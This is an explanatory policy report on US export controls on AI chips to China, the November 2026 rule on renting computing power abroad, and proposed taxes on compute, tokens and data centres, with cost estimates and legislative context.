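The effect of the controls is hard to measure because it depends on how Chinese developers would have fared without them. Chips bought legally in 2022 and 2023 were still working while the rules tightened. Chinese laboratories also have less money than American ones and would have bought fewer chips even in a free market. And the Chinese government has restricted imports itself, most obviously by holding up H200s that the American government had licensed, so part of the shortage in 2026 is due to Chinese policy. Attributing the whole gap to American controls would therefore overstate their effect, but DeepSeek's success does not show that they had none, given the high prices Chinese buyers pay for a B300.

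The chip shortage may do the most harm to developers' ability to serve customers. A developer can train one good model on a few thousand chips, but it needs many more to offer that model to millions of people or to run thousands of experiments at once. Benchmarks of its best model don't measure its capacity to do either.

### Buyers outside China

When the number of chips is fixed, banning sales to China leaves more chips for other buyers and lowers the prices they pay. Judging by the legal trade, the effect was small in 2026. If the licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October had all gone to other buyers, those buyers would have received about 2 per cent more hardware. With ITIF's elasticity of 1.15, that would have lowered the price by a little under 2 per cent. The saving would be larger compared with a market in which China could buy freely, because its companies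 would bid for millions of the same chips that American laboratories want.

In November 2026 Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies. An unusually large number of used B300 systems then came up for sale outside China, according to a Goldman Sachs specialist's note quoted by Freedom Bunker. The American rent for a B300 fell about 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, while rents inside China rose by nearly 10 per cent from mid-November. This divergence fits the theory, but a few weeks of data from one index and one reseller are thin evidence, and B200 rents rose in the same period.

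Nvidia loses less from the ban while it can sell every chip it makes to buyers elsewhere. The exception is a chip made only for China, such as the H20, which led to a write-off when it was banned. The loss will grow when the shortage ends, since Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese computing market could reach 646 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) by 2030. A commenter on the 2022 rule argued that American companies often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, which helps them stay ahead of foreign competitors. BIS agreed that trade with China mattered but kept the controls. Nvidia's revenue has since grown so fast that any effect on its research budget would be hard to find.

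The GAIN AI Act, designed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have turned this side effect into a rule by letting American companies buy AI chips before sellers could offer them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill in late 2025 after a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive ten days earlier, said that the best chips should go to American companies, and Banks asked why he had fought the bill.

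The act has not become law, but the licence conditions for the H200 keep part of it by forbidding exports that take capacity away from American buyers. Priority over Chinese customers would have helped American buyers little in 2026, because Nvidia sold so few licensed chips to China.

Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, goes further and would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to include it in this year's defence bill along with two others. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or check stocks of them, and the MATCH Act would tighten limits on the chipmaking tools that Dutch and Japanese companies sell to China. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

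The MATCH Act could be the most important measure for Chinese developers. President Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China, so banning them would change little. The number of Ascends Huawei can have made depends on chipmaking tools, and the revised bill would require foreign companies to get American permission to service the restricted machines already in Chinese factories. A factory that lost that service would make fewer chips, and Chinese developers would then also run short of the Ascends they bought because Nvidia chips were scarce.

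## The November 2026 rule on computing power rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November closed most of that route. Suppliers and operators now need an American licence before a data centre outside the United States gives companies from China, Macau and 21 other countries more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. A developer that replaced rented chips with smuggled ones would pay more than twice as much for that part of its computing. By early December the rule had been in force for only two weeks, too short a time to measure its effect on prices.

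### Renting instead of importing

In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Its older advice on cloud computing suggested that it was not. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) quotes BIS's view that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

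Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as operators built data centres there to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Import figures can't separate this trade from smuggling. Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China, also sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

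BIS tried to narrow the gap with guidance. In May 2025 it warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes, so some arrangements might need a licence, and it told exporters to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts (BIS, 2025). A year later it reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply chips to companies with Chinese parents, but added that "bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using the chips they had (BIS, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined the term.

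The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China required Chinese buyers to screen anyone using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. For most of 2026, the conditions on renting out a licensed H200 in China were clearer than those on renting out a better chip in Malaysia.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's much broader AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. It sorted countries into tiers, limited how much computing power many of them could receive, and gave approved data centre operators a simpler way to obtain chips if they met security conditions. BIS would have reviewed applications by destination, amount of computing power and the recipient's security, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule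 also covered the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and American allies had objected to it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS promised a replacement but gave few details, which left exporters unsure which older controls still applied.

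The November 2026 rule formally removes the Diffusion Rule's tiers, control on model weights and special authorisations. It starts with who will use the computing power, whereas the Diffusion Rule started with the country that would receive the chips. An operator in Poland with no Chinese customers generally needs no licence under the new rule, but would have needed one for a large order under the Diffusion Rule unless an exception applied.

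### What the November rule requires

BIS released the rule on 15 November as an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and is open to comment afterwards. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre abroad if all of the following are true:

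1. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the summed total processing performance of the chips.
2. The access goes to or benefits companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. D:5 is the American list of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
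3. The supplier knows this. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable.

Reviewers consider applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. BIS treats a later change of use as a new transfer. If a Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and then rented enough of them to a Chinese company, the operator would need a licence even though no chip had moved.

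BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share computing resources and workloads through physical or digital connections, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading customers across such sites. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight.

It is less clear whose rentals count towards the 12 million. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to significant compute for "companies" in the restricted countries, while the background section refers to "an entity". If BIS adds restricted customers' rentals together, ten Chinese firms renting 80 H100s each would put an operator over the limit, but if it counts each customer separately, the operator would stay under it.

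A data centre that was already serving restricted companies above the limit has 90 days to get a licence, which by calendar count ends on 17 February 2027. After that it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the specific prohibition that these licences would lift. Operators therefore do not know exactly which law they would break by missing the deadline.

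The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for each user. A Chinese retailer or social media company can keep renting any number of chips for this purpose if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and software that generates new content doesn't qualify, so a company can't use the exclusion to run a chatbot on the same machines.

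### Customer checks

A chip supplier must now ask the operator of a foreign data centre what checks it makes on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the operator refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. BIS says it included ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

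Operators' existing contracts may not let them collect this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises companies to identify affected customers and decide who is responsible for licensing. Resellers make customers harder to identify, because the operator may know only the company that pays the bill.

### What 12 million TPP can train

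The threshold is small compared with the computing power that leading AI companies use. National Law Review calculates how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP per unit, rounded | Units needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

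Twenty-eight eight-chip B300 servers would pass the threshold and, at $550,000 each, cost about $15 million. They would draw roughly half a megawatt, far below the 10 megawatts at which BIS had earlier asked exporters to look more closely. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed one customer to receive more than twice as much TPP in a year without a licence, though that limit applied to shipments, while the new threshold applies to access.

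TPP converts easily into training compute. Dividing by 16 bits gives the number of operations a second, and a 90-day run lasts 7,776,000 seconds. At 40 per cent of peak speed, which is generous:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At 25 per cent of peak, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁴. Training with 8-bit numbers could double either figure, but each operation would be less precise.

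| Training run | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3, 2.788 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ operations, at 40% of peak | 13 months |
| 10²⁶ operations, at 40% of peak | More than 10 years |

The largest American training runs probably now use well over 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026. If final runs took 9.6 per cent of this, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $570 million. At $2.50 per chip-hour, with the chips running at 25 per cent of peak performance, that buys about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, around a hundred times what the threshold allows in 90 days. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the run sizes are not public and Anthropic uses several kinds of chip.

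Below the threshold, a restricted company can't train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful, but it can train a good one. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling 2.8-fold a year, then two years after V3's release a developer could match it in about three weeks on 760 H100s. Unless BIS lowers the TPP limit, it would therefore permit better models each year.

The rule also restricts large training runs more than experiments. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of 14 unconnected operators and have almost 10,000 chips without any operator passing the limit. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, because joining the sites might make them linked data centres, but many experiments need only a few hundred chips. Suppliers and BIS would have to notice the pattern across operators that don't share customer lists.

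### Licences for six countries

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS says these countries pose an unusually high risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Reviewers will consider how well each country enforces export controls and works with BIS.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The reports include the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). American companies must still obey the separate limit on computing for restricted customers. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only approved entities.

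BIS threatens consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States and a lower status in American export rules. The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

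### Chips made to order

A restricted company can also get advanced chips by designing its own and paying a foreign foundry, or contract chipmaker, to make them. BIS presumes that logic chips made with the most advanced processes are controlled data centre chips unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. The November rule removes two ways of overcoming this presumption for designers in China, the five newly listed countries and some others. Most of those designers now need approved or authorised status.

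A foundry or packager also needs a licence to transfer a controlled chip to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. The change affects some American partners, including Israel. Holland & Knight warns that designers based there can't become authorised and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. If that delays new accelerators, AI developers everywhere will have fewer alternatives to Nvidia, and weaker competition may let Nvidia charge more.

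### What Chinese developers would pay

A Chinese developer that rents more than the limit abroad has several choices, with very different costs:

- It can stay if the operator gets a licence, and pay roughly the same rent.
- It can split its work between unconnected operators and give up large training runs.
- It can rent in the United States. National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover American data centres, because chips installed there have not been exported. Rents there may be no higher, but capacity is scarce.
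- It can buy B300s on the grey market at home, where an hour of use costs more than twice the American rent.
- It can move to Huawei's Ascend chips, if it can get enough of them.

If a developer spent a fifth of its compute budget on rented B300s abroad and replaced them all on the grey market, its compute bill would rise by about 24 per cent and its development costs by 15 per cent. That is more than a 25 per cent levy on all its hardware would add. If it couldn't replace the chips at all, it would lose a fifth of its computing. With compute needs falling threefold a year, this would delay it by about two and a half months.

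It is hard to estimate what share of their computing Chinese companies rent abroad, and some may rent none. But the trade could be large, since Megaspeed may have bought 70,000 to 85,000 chips, about a hundred times the number needed to pass the new threshold.

The recent rise in Chinese rents and fall in American B300 rents can't yet be attributed to the rule. Part of the American fall may predate it, operators still have until February to get licences, and neither figure covers Southeast Asia.

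### What operators and their other customers would pay

Southeast Asian operators could lose Chinese customers and wait longer for new chips. If a licence takes three months, an operator that has already paid for the hardware would lose about $5,000 in rent for each H100, at $2.74 an hour and 85 per cent use. If it pays only on delivery, its main cost is the empty building, about $460 per chip in the earlier worked example. American cloud companies in the same countries can avoid the wait, so the rule helps them compete with local firms.

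Customer checks would add more to the cost of each chip-hour for small operators than for large ones. If an operator spent $1 million a year on lawyers, audits and reporting, that would add about 1 cent to each chip-hour with 10,000 chips and 13 cents with 1,000. The larger operator could absorb this, but the smaller one's costs would rise by about 5 per cent of the $2.74 hourly rent. The $1 million is an assumption, but any fixed cost would favour large cloud companies.

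Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect anyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies a data centre abroad, even in an allied country. Lenders have reason to ask how much of a project's revenue comes from restricted customers. An operator that depends on one large Chinese tenant might then pay more to borrow.

Other customers, including those with no Chinese connection, may have to disclose who owns them and what they use the chips for. They could still benefit if the chips that Chinese companies give up ease the shortage. A startup in Singapore, for example, might pay less for an hour of computing but spend more time on paperwork.

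### Whether BIS has the power

BIS's authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 law clearly covers one foreign company selling computing time to another. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly let it restrict cloud access, which suggests BIS thought it needed more authority.

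The House passed that bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). Representative Michael Lawler, its sponsor, told Congress that "physical export controls" don't apply to remote access. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

BIS's best argument is that it is still controlling chips. It has long restricted shipments according to their end use, so requiring a licence for a new shipment to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies looks like a normal export control. The case is weaker for chips already installed, because BIS has to argue that renting a server to a different customer is a "transfer", even though the same company keeps it in the same building.

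BIS's most disputed claim is that its 2023 ban on chips "for an entity" in a restricted country always covered data centres where such an entity used more than half the compute. It asks companies that broke the ban, as it now reads it, to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and National Law Review accuses it of applying the prohibition retroactively. An operator can point to BIS's statement that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS can reply that the statement was about cloud services in general, and that by May 2025 it had warned companies about AI training.

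### Arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is that if training a model on 10,000 B300s in China would help the Chinese military, training it on the same chips in Malaysia would help just as much. Legal rental abroad also weakened the export ban, because a developer that could rent at the world price had little reason to pay smugglers or settle for weaker chips. BIS says the new control is a logical extension of the old ones.

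The same argument counts against the rule's own limits. A Chinese company may still be able to rent computing power in Virginia that it would need a licence to rent in Malaysia. American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily, which is a reasonable ground for treating it differently, but the computing power would be equally useful to the company.

Opponents can also argue that renting is the safest way to supply chips, because the operator can see who is paying and cut off a customer, while nobody can recall a server that has reached Shenzhen. Renting also serves Huang's aim of keeping Chinese developers on American hardware. But the safety argument assumes that operators know who their customers are, which Megaspeed's case puts in doubt.

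The rule's effect depends on whether Chinese developers can replace the computing power they lose. In 2024 they might have bought H20s, and smuggled chips were much cheaper. In late 2026, Ascends are scarce and grey-market servers are expensive, so losing foreign rentals would probably cost them more. BIS could soften the effect by approving most existing arrangements, since case-by-case review doesn't commit it to approve or refuse them.

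## Proposals to tax computing power

Tariffs and export controls apply to chips when they cross a border. A compute tax would apply to the computing itself, including work on chips already running in American data centres. Politicians, investors and economists proposed many versions in 2026, but Congress had passed none by early December. The versions aimed at data centres would add about 1 to 7 per cent to the cost of developing AI if operators passed on the full tax.

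### What the proposals would tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers levies ranging from taxes on personal data to taxes on layoffs, and only a minority concern computing. The table sorts the main computing proposals by tax base.

| Tax base | Proposed by | Rate | Who would pay the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Kevin O'Neil, Rockefeller Foundation | Not stated | Data centre operators or chip importers |
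| Computing time | Simon Johnson, economist | Not stated | Whoever runs the chips |
| Large training runs | Sammet and Wale, hackathon entrants | $1bn for a model like GPT-3 | The developer |
| Tokens | Mark Cuban, investor | Under 50 cents per million | Commercial AI providers |
| Tokens or AI revenue | Representative Greg Casar | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | Large AI companies |
| Data centre electricity | Representative Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres above 1 megawatt |
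| Data centre revenue | Senator Ron Wyden | "Low single-digit" | Data centre operators |
| Data centre revenue | Senator Ruben Gallego | 10% | Data centre operators |
| AI companies' shares | Senator Bernie Sanders | 50%, once | Companies with over $200m of AI receipts |

Taxes on chips and computing time are ideas more than plans. O'Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, suggests taxing energy, chips or compute time because governments can measure them, and cites the 15 per cent fee on chip sales to China as an example. Nvidia sold few chips under that fee, so it was hardly a test. Johnson, a Nobel laureate, told *The Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax is a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". The economist Brian Albrecht quotes this remark and disagrees with it in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), an article in the newsletter Economic Forces. *Will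 businesses be taxed for using AI?*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes a variant in which the company that provides the model would pay tax based on the number of operations.

Sammet and Wale wanted to tax only large training runs. Sammet and Wale wrote their formula in 2023 for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence. In its simplest form it is:

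tax = rate × number of parameters × bytes of new training data

The tax on a small model is close to zero however much data it uses, and training runs below a threshold are exempt. The proposal sets the rate at about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte, so that a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, trained on 45 terabytes of text, would owe $1 billion. By the proposal's own estimate, this is 200 times the cost of the training run, so the main aim is to stop such runs, and revenue is secondary. A model with the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4 Pro would owe $9.1 billion if trained on the same amount of text.

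The formula tracks the number of operations well for a model that uses all its parameters on every token, but many newer models use only some of them. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters on each token, so the formula would tax it as though it did 33 times as much computing as it does. Developers could reduce the tax without doing any less computing by building smaller models that use every parameter. They could also train for longer on the same text without raising the tax, since the formula counts the data but not the number of passes through it.

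Sanders would tax the companies instead. His June 2026 bill would take half of each large AI company's equity for a sovereign wealth fund that could pay money to Americans every year, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Because the tax is one-time and on shares, it adds nothing to the price of a chip-hour. It could still make AI more expensive to develop, because developers that lose money need investors, who would want a higher return on new money if they feared a second tax. The bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories share chips with the rest of their companies, so after a split one side would have to rent from the other.

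### A charge per token

Cuban proposed his tax in May 2026. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, he would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices. He argued that a charge per token would push providers to waste fewer tokens, for example by storing and reusing earlier work, which would ease the strain on the power grid.

A tax of 50 cents per million tokens, his ceiling, looks small beside some prices and large beside others.

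| Price per million tokens | Tax as a share of the price |
|---|---|
| $4 for input | 12.5% |
| $20 for output | 2.5% |
| $2 for input | 25% |
| $10 for output | 5% |

Customers buy both input and output tokens. An AI agent that reads ten tokens for each one it writes would spend $60 on 11 million tokens at the higher pair of prices, and the tax would add $5.50, or 9 per cent. At the lower pair, it would add 18 per cent. Providers also tend to charge much less for input they have stored from an earlier request. If they charged a tenth of the $4 price and the tax still applied to those tokens, the tax would exceed the price and discourage the reuse that Cuban wants.

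A fixed tax takes up a larger share of the price as prices fall. If the price of a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, in line with the compute needed to reach it, input that first cost $4 would cost 44 cents after two years. A fixed tax of 50 cents, initially 12.5 per cent of the price, would then exceed the price before tax, whereas a tax set at 12.5 per cent would fall with the price. Customers who always buy the newest model might not notice the difference, because its price may not fall at all. The fixed tax would weigh most on small and older models.

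A charge per operation also takes a larger share of the rent on newer chips, because they perform each operation more cheaply. In late 2026 an H100 rented for about $2.74 an hour, and a B300, with 3.4 times the TPP, for $7.19. A tax per operation that came to 20 per cent of the H100's rent would come to 26 per cent of the B300's. A fixed charge per chip-hour takes a larger share of the rent on older chips. A charge of 55 cents an hour is 20 per cent of the H100's rent but only 8 per cent of the B300's, so it would encourage companies to use fewer, more powerful chips.

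Cuban expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million tokens, that would require taxing 20,000 trillion tokens a year. The sum looks attainable. If all of Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 had come from the agent described above, at the higher pair of prices, the company would have owed $1.6 billion for that quarter.

Legislators would also have to define a token. Tokens are pieces of text whose size the model's designer chooses, so the same document can contain more tokens for one model than for another. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, doubts that anyone can define the unit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Stating a rate is also difficult. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed "a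 fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process. If the unit were a token, a tenth of a cent would be $1,000 per million tokens, or 50 times the $20 price of output. Cuban's ceiling is $0.50 per million.

Casar's bill, introduced in August 2026, avoids part of this problem by taxing value. A company would pay on the value of the tokens it sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, gives rates of 2 per cent on tokens and 3 per cent on transactions while unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5 per cent. At those rates the token charge is a backstop that would matter only if a company sold its tokens for less than two thirds of their value. Casar told an interviewer that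 taxing both tokens and revenue stops companies from gaming the tax by redefining tokens, according to an exchange reproduced on TaxProf Blog.

For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a company would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, which would be difficult to prove. Cuban exempts open models entirely, so customers could easily avoid his tax by switching to them. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objected that Cuban's tax would make foreign models more attractive and require the government to track all use of AI. His first point is strongest for open models, since some of the best known, including DeepSeek's, are Chinese.

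### A tax on data centre revenue

The proposals most likely to become law concern data centres. In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden presented the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which sets out a tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. Receipts are easy to measure when a cloud company rents chips to a developer, but Google receives no payment when it trains a model on its own chips.

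The staff therefore propose a minimum taxable amount. They would add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, a year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry, then tax the total if it exceeded actual receipts. The minimum could apply, for example, to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to any data centre that sells most of its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in half a year, so the minimum would apply even to a small cloud company that rented mainly to Anthropic.

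All but the largest operators would get an exemption for equipment from before 2024, in proportion to its share of the site's assets. This would rarely help AI companies, because most of their chips are newer. The staff left open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. Until Congress settled that, the tax would give companies a reason to build abroad, much as a broad tariff would.

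If developers bear the full tax and compute is 60 per cent of their costs, a 3 per cent rate would raise the price of a chip-hour by 3.1 per cent and the cost of developing AI by 1.9 per cent. At that rate, Anthropic would have paid roughly $300 million more for its $9.9 billion of compute in the third quarter of 2026. Gallego's 10 per cent tax would add 6.7 per cent to development costs. Salinas's tax on electricity would add less than 1 per cent, because a modern accelerator and its share of cooling draw about 2 kilowatts, which would be taxed at about 2 cents an hour. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxable electricity.

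The libertarian Cato Institute has criticised the Wyden tax for ignoring profit. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, Michel (2026) gives the example of a $1 billion data centre with revenue of $220 million and a profit of $33 million (15 per cent of revenue). A tax of 3 per cent of revenue would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes take 80 per cent of the profit, nothing would be left. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the share of profit taken by all taxes would rise from 24 to 44 per cent.

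Michel's arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the operator can't raise its price. All American operators of any size would owe the same tax, and rents would need to rise by only 3.1 per cent to cover it. In 2026 customers were paying far larger increases than that. The objection is stronger for operators with long fixed-price contracts, and a revenue tax does take a larger share of profit when margins are thin. The biggest cloud companies, Wyden's stated targets, could bear the tax more easily than their smaller competitors.

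Wyden released draft legislation| on 23 October with the rate still blank.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced Wyden's draft tax on data centres together with a bill to extend unemployment insurance and support workers displaced by AI. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) notes that the draft sets a higher rate for data centres that the biggest cloud companies use.

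The November elections improved its chances. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Wyden will chair the committee that writes tax law. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. Bills that haven't passed will lapse in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a data centre tax on its own but might attach one to a highway bill or a vote on the debt limit. Post-election surveys by Mayer Brown and Akin, another law firm, list no new tax on tokens or computing.

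Opponents are organising too. ALEC, a network of conservative state legislators, has a model law, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, that would bar states and towns from taxing AI differently from other software.

### Full first-year depreciation

American tax law also makes chips cheaper. A company normally deducts the cost of a server from its taxable profit over several years as the machine wears out. Under 100 per cent bonus depreciation, it deducts the full cost in the first year. The total deduction is the same, but it is worth more because the company gets it sooner.

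Bonus depreciation lets the buyer of a $40,000 accelerator deduct the full price in the first year, which saves $8,400 of tax at the 21 per cent corporate rate. The usual schedule for computers spreads the deduction over six tax years, which makes the savings worth about $7,150 today at an interest rate of 10 per cent. The difference is about $1,250, or 3 per cent of the price. Without bonus depreciation, the owner would need to earn about 4 per cent more from the hardware before tax to get the same return after tax. That would raise the cost of a chip-hour by 3.1 per cent and of developing AI by 1.8 per cent, about as much as Wyden's tax would at a rate of 3 per cent.

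OpenAI and Anthropic gain little directly from the deduction because they don't yet make taxable profits. The cloud companies that own the chips benefit from it, and competition may lead them to pass on some of the saving through lower rents.

Wyden, Gallego and Senator Mark Warner would all end bonus depreciation for data centres. Warner introduced his version, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, in July. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) cites a Tax Foundation estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That seems low. Ending the deduction would raise about $130 billion over the decade if companies kept buying $350 billion of AI hardware a year, half of what the Senate staff expect the biggest cloud companies to spend on data centres in 2026. Part of the gap may be due to spending abroad, which doesn't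 qualify for the deduction, and to Warner's exemption for buildings with a high environmental rating.

Whether bonus depreciation is a subsidy depends on what it is compared with. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* calls it neutral. When a company deducts the full price at once, the government in effect pays 21 per cent of the cost and later takes 21 per cent of the returns. The company puts in 79 per cent and keeps 79 per cent, so its rate of return is the same as with no tax. Companies also deduct wages at once, so bonus depreciation only gives spending on chips the same tax treatment as spending on wages.

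But employers and workers also pay payroll taxes on wages, which don't apply to chips. A company that borrows to buy chips can usually deduct the interest as well, which turns neutral treatment into a subsidy. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, points out that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy would change the depreciation rules for that reason. Ending the deduction for data centres alone would solve only part of the problem, since other machines that replace workers would still qualify for it.

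### Replacing lost wage taxes

One argument for taxing compute is about the government's own income. It has four steps:

1. The government depends on taxes on work. The Congressional Budget Office expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes.
2. AI will shift income from workers to the owners of machines.
3. The law taxes capital more lightly than labour, so revenue will fall as a share of the economy even if the economy grows.
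4. Compute will grow as wages shrink, so it is the natural thing to tax instead.

Critics mostly dispute the second step. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that labour's share of income has fallen by only about 0.1 per cent a year over 73 years, and that the offsetting rise in the non-labour share came from housing and self-employment rather than machinery. ITIF calculates that labour's share, now about 57 per cent, would have to drop 5 percentage points in a single year for tax revenue to fall.

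Tax revenue can keep rising and still fall behind what the government needs to spend. If the government takes 30 per cent of labour income and 15 per cent of capital income, a drop in labour's share of income from 57 to 52 per cent, however long it took, would cost it 0.75 per cent of GDP, or about $230 billion a year in today's economy. History can't settle whether a tax on computing power is needed, since its supporters expect AI to have effects that earlier machines did not.

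The fourth step of the argument is weaker, because Cuban's $10 billion is about half a per cent of payroll tax receipts. Anton Korinek, an economist who takes the risk to jobs seriously, told *The Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". A much higher rate would raise more. For example, a 25 per cent levy on the $700 billion that the biggest cloud companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026 would raise $175 billion if their spending didn't change, or about $125 billion if it fell in line with ITIF's elasticity of 1.15. But that revenue would depend on a construction boom, which is an unreliable way to fund pensions.

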